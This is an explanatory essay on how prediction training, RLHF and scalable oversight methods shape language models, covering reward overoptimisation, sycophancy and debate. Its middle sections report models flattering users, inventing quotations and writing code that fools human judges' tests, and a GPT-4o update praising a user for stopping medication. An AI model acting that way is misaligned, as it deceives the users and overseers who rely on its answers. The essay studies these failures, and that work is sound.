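In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on about 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares where the players had put their discs. The moves were legal but random. The network got no rules and no picture of a board, and its only task was to predict the next square. It learned to propose legal moves with an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. When the researchers left one of the four opening moves out of the training data, which removed about a quarter of all possible games, the network still played legally in games that began that way, so it could not have been relying on remembered games.

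The researchers then trained a second, small network to identify what was on each square from the first network's internal activity, and it was right more than 98% of the time. To test whether the first network used this information, they changed its internal activity as if a disc had flipped from black to white. Its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a model of what produces them and use it.

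Othello is an easy test, though, because the list of moves determines the board completely, the board has only 64 squares, and random play takes the network through a wide variety of positions. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose a task closer to ordinary life and trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The transformers gave valid directions nearly every time, which would suggest that they had learned the map.

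The researchers then tested whether the transformers predicted the same possible turns after different routes to the same corner. The transformers often failed this test. When the researchers drew the street map that the predictions implied, it had streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets at impossible angles. These errors mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. When the researchers forced a wrong turn about once in a hundred steps, the share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds for a model trained on shortest routes. A model trained on random journeys did much better.

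Together, the two studies suggest that a network trained on prediction learns as much of a world model as is useful for predicting its training data. If every training journey is a shortest route, the network can predict the next turn well enough from a patchwork of remembered connections, and learning the real map would do little to reduce the loss. More varied data help, but it is less clear that more data of the same kind would.

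A single network may also switch back and forth between copying patterns and understanding as it trains. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of a model saved at many points during training. In one test, they showed it a series of arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern will answer 4 instead of 8. A model with 32 billion parameters got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable throughout. The swings also appeared in the model's probabilities, so the scoring problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described cannot explain them.

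Wen and colleagues explain these swings as a competition between shallow and general solutions for a limited number of parameters, in which the latest batch of text can change which solution prevails. Larger models used general methods more often, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks. "Parrot" is therefore a reasonable description of some models on some tasks at some moments. Among the models tested, it described the larger ones less accurately but still applied to them at times.

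### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained on people's text isn't necessarily limited to their level of ability. Suppose a web page lists numbers together with their two prime factors, for example "8,633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model that sees 8,633 and has to predict what comes next must find the factors, which is much harder, and with large enough primes no known method would be fast enough.

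The same asymmetry appears in less artificial text. The results section of a scientific paper describes the outcome of an experiment, so predicting it well would require knowing that outcome beforehand. A writer may have spent days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time. A person can make a mistake without knowing the right answer or how they go wrong, but predicting the mistake requires knowing both. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a character less clever than she is.

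He concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that a system that was good at it would probably not think the way people do. If he is right, the superintelligence step does not depend on the reasoning step.

Readers who commented on the post mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but several thought he had claimed more than that. One objection is that comparing the difficulty of two tasks makes little sense without saying how well each must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than living an ordinary human life, but predicting it moderately well may be easier. Another is that almost any task, even calculating digits of π, has room for performance beyond the human level, and this does not show how much of that room a real network will use.

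Language models already predict text better than people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes this to two kinds of memory. Models retain facts from an enormous amount of training text, and they have nearly perfect recall of the words earlier in the passage. In reading experiments, a name like Tupelo, the town where Elvis Presley was born, was far less predictable to people than to the models. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction does not stop at human level. But the advantage comes from remembering more, and his argument also requires predictors that infer more than people do.

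There is a further gap between predicting well and writing well. The actress may be brilliant, but if she plays a mediocre chess player faithfully, she will play mediocre chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, made this precise. Suppose k experts, who all face the same kinds of problem and contribute equally to the training data, would earn average scores of R₁ to R_k. A model that imitates the mixture perfectly, and gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, earns

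(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k.

In this idealised setting, the model can never do better than the best expert, because an average cannot be higher than its highest member.

The ceiling disappears if one lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how the program chooses from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each answer as often as its probability indicates, and near 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders. At temperature 1, the program plays the best move 40% of the time. Near 0, it plays the best move almost every time, as if the players had voted, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%.

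Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, excluding players rated above a set cutoff. The training data contained only the written moves and the results, not the rules. The models with cutoffs of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500 when the temperature was near 0. The improvement came from a few moments in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

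The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player is much like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, which averaging removes. In their account, players rated 1,500 tend to miss the same things, so averaging does not raise their play to a 2,000 rating. In support, Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger group's moves varied less.

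If the 60% in the example all fall into the same trap, the program at low temperature will fall into it every time and do worse than the average player. A vote also can't choose a good move that hardly anybody plays, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which a panel of professionals would not have picked. Averaging took a chess program from beginner to roughly the level of a decent club player, while training that rewarded winning took Go programs far beyond the best players. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

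In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could outperform the people it learns from. They invented a world of fictional people and places, along with experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. Averaging worked here too. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right because the experts' errors were all different.

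The second way is to learn each subject from the people who know it. A model trained on text by experts in different areas was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Real text is a bit like this, since lawyers write more about contracts than cryptographers do. This explains how a chatbot can discuss more subjects than any one person. But on each subject the model is only as good as the people who know it best. Superintelligence requires more than that, because a system that matched the best lawyer in law and the best cryptographer in cryptography would have more breadth than any individual but would not surpass the best person in either field.

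The third way is to combine facts that no single expert has. For example, one expert knows who a woman's employer is, another knows where that employer was born, and the question asks for the employer's birthplace. This was much harder. After training on 80,000 examples of such combinations within one expert's knowledge, the model answered 34% of questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together, even though it recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. When it could write down the intermediate step, it answered over 60%.

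This third way comes closest to producing new knowledge, but scale helped it least. In Abreu and colleagues' preliminary tests, larger models did only slightly better, and they cite earlier work in which the gap between knowing facts and combining them did not shrink as models grew. More varied examples and written-out steps helped more. Their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

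## What human feedback added and where it failed, 2022–2025

Human feedback could in principle teach a language model a skill that none of its sources had, much as it had trained a program to play the Atari game Enduro at a superhuman level. The obvious test is RLHF, the method used to train InstructGPT. RLHF made language models much more useful, but it also rewarded answers that only looked good.

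### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three steps. In the first, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs, and OpenAI used such comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Christiano and colleagues had used for clips of a robot, turns the scores of two answers into the predicted chance P that a rater will prefer one to the other. Training reduces −log P for the answer the rater preferred.

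Suppose the reward model scores one explanation of the moon landing at 0.4 and another at 1.2. The model predicts a 31% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. If the rater had chosen the second, the loss would have been 0.37. Training reduces the loss of 1.17 by raising the first score and lowering the second. If the scores moved to 0.9 and 0.8, the predicted chance would rise to 52% and the loss would fall to 0.64.

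Only differences between these scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and no score means "correct". OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A positive score therefore means the reward model gave an answer a higher score than the contractors' average.

The third step is reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with no new human ratings. For each answer y to a prompt x, the model earns

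r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the probability the model now gives to that answer and π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, and β sets its size. Take β = 0.1 and an answer that scores 1.2 but has become 1,000 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.51. An answer that scores 0.8 and has become no more likely keeps its 0.8, so it now counts for more. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

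### New ability or existing ability

In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt that included examples. Two of the researchers had found that prompt in a contest in which each spent an hour trying out prompts. Some of the gain was therefore available without further training.

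InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although OpenAI's training data for this stage contained very little of either. GPT-3 could already do both with careful prompting. The feedback seems to have taught the model a general habit of doing what the prompt asks, which carried over to abilities it had gained in pretraining. But scores fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed some ordinary pretraining back into the third step.

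The most direct evidence comes from GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed in both directions. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on the SAT's mathematics questions fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Multiple-choice questions also require little skill in composing an answer, where feedback should help most. Still, if RLHF had made GPT-4 substantially more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, the average should have risen more.

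Results like these led to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces to Zhou and colleagues. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. Supporters point out that a few examples, or changes to a few parameters, can be enough to make a pretrained model perform a complex task.

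Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. In their experiments, performance in mathematics, coding and other areas kept improving along a power law as they added post-training examples, and models got better at using knowledge that was not in their pretraining data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that gave a pretrained model only the shallow part of what later training teaches. This made its answers safe and less toxic, but the fully trained model still did better on school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions.

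The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a few examples may draw out an ability that many more would improve. Raghavendra and colleagues' gains came from additional examples, so they are weak evidence of what people's preferences between answers can add. On that question, the GPT-4 result remains the best evidence from this period, and it suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

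### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates the judgment of the people it learned from, and reinforcement learning reinforces high-scoring answers even when the score is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on those labels. They then selected or trained for answers that scored well on one of the new models, and checked those answers with the original model, whose score they treated as the truth.

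The predicted score kept rising, but the true score rose only at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The simplest way to optimise is to draw n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new answers. For this method it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score follows

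R = d(α − βd).

α reflects how much the first bit of optimisation helps, and β how quickly the reward model's flaws undo the gain. (This β is unrelated to the one in the drift penalty.) The true score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With the made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per question.

| Answers drawn per question | Divergence | True score |
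|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these constants, drawing 60,000 answers per question would give worse results than drawing ten. The shape of the curve is better supported than the constants. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

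Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not raise the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

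Some newer methods train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Developers still lack a good rule for how much optimisation a given set of comparisons can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

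More scale can at least reduce this kind of failure, since a bigger reward model trained on more data predicts the raters' judgments more accurately. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the "raters" were right by definition. Real people approve of some wrong answers, and a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would also score those answers highly.

### Answers that please and answers that are right

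Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user said they were really not sure.

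To find out whether the ratings encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The two can conflict when a user is mistaken. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that corrected it with persuasive answers that agreed. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time, even when the correction included a full explanation. In another test on these misconceptions, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the picks were still sycophantic, while a perfect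 judge choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%.

Preference ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Even models with only pretraining moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and more so if that person was a professor. This is unsurprising in a system that predicts human text, since professors are usually right. But models with only pretraining largely kept their answers after a plain objection, while every model with later training gave way more often, including those that had so far learned only from demonstrations and not from preference ratings.

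Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named another answer, most of the later-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Someone weighing evidence would need a better reason to abandon a firmly held answer. They tested small models, with around 7 or 8 billion parameters.

A model can also win approval for wrong answers without agreeing with the person judging them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the help of a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The judges saw answers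 from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| | Rise in approval after RLHF | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
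| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. After RLHF, the reading model invented statistics and quotations that the judges found more convincing than its earlier inventions. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests the judges ran. In one example, its program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the judge easily recognized it as incorrect.

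The judges worked under a time limit, and the models had only 7 billion parameters. The programming reward also did not come directly from people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people checked programs with a few easy tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. As a control, they also tried rewarding true correctness instead. Correctness then improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

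In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled anger. In one widely shared reply, it congratulated a user for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and to the training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

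Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and followed the users' response. Both the testers and the users had given human feedback, but the testers' vague unease turned out to be a better guide than the users' ratings. OpenAI later said it would let such judgements block a release even when the metrics look good.

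The users' reactions before and after release are hard to compare with research on sycophancy, which mostly looks at whether answers change. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that these studies do not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

### Disagreement and the capacity of feedback

OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. Raters also disagree with each other. Two of InstructGPT's raters agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models already predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater did, with 72% accuracy for the raters they had learned from and 70% for other raters.

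Even experts can disagree about how good a chatbot's answers are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to messages about mental health, using the same written scoring guide. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in scores reflects differences between the answers and near 0 if almost none of it does. Across the eight qualities rated, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

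Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not simply because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the patient talking, and the third gave more weight to the patient's culture. If the first gives an answer 1 out of 5 and the second gives it 5, a reward model trained on the average learns to score it 3, which neither of them believes is right. Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide, and in real training raters usually compare answers, which may be easier than scoring them. But hiring more raters would only produce a more precise average of the same views.

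Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that there is a more general limit. What a person wants first has to become a judgement in his mind, and that judgement then has to become a rating. Each stage can pass on only so much information, and the narrower of the two limits the whole. In the simplest version of Cao's result, a system has to identify which of M equally likely things a person wants. If feedback carries C bits about this, the system will be wrong at least

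1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

of the time. With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, that is 50%. With about a million possibilities, it is 75%. More ratings do not help as long as C stays the same.

The last condition matters most. If a second rater notices what the first one missed, asking both increases C. The bound therefore limits the model when raters all miss the same things, as Wen and colleagues' judges did when they all ran easy tests. Using the bound to predict how good a real model can get would also require measuring C for real raters.

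Ratings contain little information. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 of InstructGPT's rankings had covered nine answers, they would have carried about 76 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Turing made a similar point about rewards and punishments. So little information is more likely to have changed which existing abilities GPT-3 used than to have taught it much chemistry or law.

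But a small amount of feedback does not by itself keep a machine at human level. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after 4.9 million games of self-play, whose results, at one bit per game, come to about 600 kilobytes. Search supplied the rest of the training signal, and the game results were always correct. Human feedback differs most in that it can be wrong. A rater who cannot tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one can provide millions of bits of feedback without steering the model towards correct proofs.

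### Better raters, written principles and feedback from AI

Developers could respond by finding better raters, giving them more time or asking several of them about each answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences. This leaves the errors that everyone makes, as with the chess models trained on weak players. In Jafari and colleagues' case, it would also obscure disagreements that a chatbot's users might want it to respect.

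Another reply is to have people write principles and let a model apply them. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to such principles. Other systems use an AI judge to choose between answers, as a human rater would. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, report that AI feedback costs much less than human feedback and performs comparably. People can also think harder about a principle than about each of thousands of comparisons. But an AI judge can apply a principle such as "be truthful" only as far as it can tell what is true.

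Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. The reward model selected fewer sycophantic answers when they put an explicit request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. It had evidently learned more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge.

Both replies leave the judge roughly as capable as before. Other researchers have tried to help people judge work that is too hard for them, or have replaced human judgement with automatic checks where possible. Srivastava and Aggarwal still describe RLHF as the dominant method for making models behave as people want, but credit rewards from automatic checks with significant improvements in reasoning.

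Newer models are less sycophantic by their developers' measures. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google DeepMind reported a reduction for Gemini 3. These comparisons don't show how much sycophancy remains. On BrokenMath, a test that gives models plausible but false mathematical statements, the best model in the original evaluation went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

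## Feedback on work that people cannot judge unaided, 2023–2026

Better raters and written principles are of little use when nobody can tell whether an answer is good. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could say with confidence whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A rater could still score it, but training on that score would risk the same sycophancy and over-optimisation as in RLHF.

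McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues thought, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), that typical people could already no longer consistently judge language models' output without help. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, each of which depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Method | What the person does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the model's answers | A person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone |
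| Debate | Picks the winner of an argument between two models | Lying is harder than refuting a lie |
| AI-written critique | Grades an answer with a list of its possible faults at hand | Checking a reported fault is easier than finding it |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels examples and makes some mistakes | The model already understands the task and will not simply copy the mistakes |

### One step of iterated amplification

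*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on puzzles. One puzzle amounts to following a trail through 64 lockers, each containing the number of the next locker to open. The question might be where a trail starting at locker 5 leads after 13 steps. Suppose the person can open only one locker and the model can reliably follow only six steps.

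The person asks the model where six steps from locker 5 lead, and it answers 40. The person then asks another copy where six steps from locker 40 lead, and it answers 22. Finally, the person opens locker 22 and finds the number 9, which answers the original question. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "9" to that question without splitting it up. After enough examples, the model can follow 13 steps by itself. The person can then use it to answer questions about 26 or 27 steps, so each round roughly doubles the length of the trail.

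AlphaGo Zero similarly learned from its own search, but the rules of Go determined who had won. In amplification, only how the person splits questions and combines answers determines what counts as a good result.

On five puzzles of this kind, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. A hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up real problems.

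Christiano and colleagues also discuss a real problem, choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Waiting to see which design works better could take ten years. A person could instead ask copies of the model to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, and other copies could break the cost down into construction, maintenance and disruption. Dividing the work this way doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from the combined work of ten copies even if it is only 10% better than the work of one.

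It is less clear that this would keep working. Mistakes in the smaller answers carry into the final one. If each of the two locker answers is right 95% of the time, both are right only about 90% of the time. A flaw in a transport plan may also be visible only to somebody who understands the whole plan, in which case no copy working on one part will report it.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge and training them with a reward for winning. A novice who can't tell whether a superhuman Go program's move is good can still count the score after two copies of the program play out the game from that move.

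The same idea works for counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater claims there are 78,500 and must also say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those two counts must be wrong, so the opponent points to a wrong half, and the first debater must split that half again. After 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do some addition and test that number, whereas checking the original claim directly would have meant testing a million numbers.

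In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a proposed solution quickly is limited to the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect and people are not reliable algorithms. In practice, an honest debater might also need an enormous amount of computing to know which part of an argument is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes forms of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation.

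Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% under the same three conditions.

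Khan and colleagues then selected more persuasive arguments. On these questions, greater persuasiveness made the AI judges less accurate when an adviser argued alone, but more accurate when debaters argued against each other. This matters for training because RLHF roughly amounts to optimising a model to convince a judge.

The judges were at a disadvantage only because they had not read the story. A verified quotation can often settle a question about a story, but it can't show that a long proof is sound. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat a single adviser but was not clearly better than letting the judge answer alone.

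In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges, with no hidden text to draw on. The researchers ensured that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Judges picked the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while a single adviser did not improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, weighted votes by groups of judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

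Debate helped people with questions outside their expertise. But a reward model trained on the individual judges' decisions would learn from labels that were wrong more than 40% of the time.

AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall may have been due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with each solution. Adding the critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

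Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This is the more useful kind of gain, because accepting wrong solutions teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

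### CriticGPT

OpenAI had already tried giving people a single critique. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and ranked several critiques of it. OpenAI then used RLHF to make CriticGPT write more critiques like the ones the contractors preferred. The contractors could judge a critique well because they knew where the bug was, even if they would have struggled to find it themselves.

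Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a human reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that had already entered the training data as examples of good work.

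CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it caught alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. Working with such a critic is a good remedy if the raters' only problem is that they overlook faults, but it helps less if they can't tell real faults from imaginary ones.

By a rough extrapolation, a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did. The human feedback was unusually good, though, because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves and knew where they were. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better chatbot, a test that would have been expensive. They warn that a critic could remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

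### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor's judgement as it is. Burns and colleagues couldn't test people supervising a superhuman language model, so they put a weak model in the person's place. They fine-tuned a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well GPT-4 could have done, they fine-tuned another copy on correct answers. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered is

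(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly would recover none of it.

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | With the best change to the method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About 25% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the same weakest supervisor and strongest student |
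| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever above 20% | About 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the detailed results give a median of about 25% for the widest gap. Either way, the student outperformed its supervisor. The improvement to nearly 80% came from an extra training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels. In chess, results improved when the small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. For predicting preferences, the researchers first trained the student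 to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without data on which answers people had liked.

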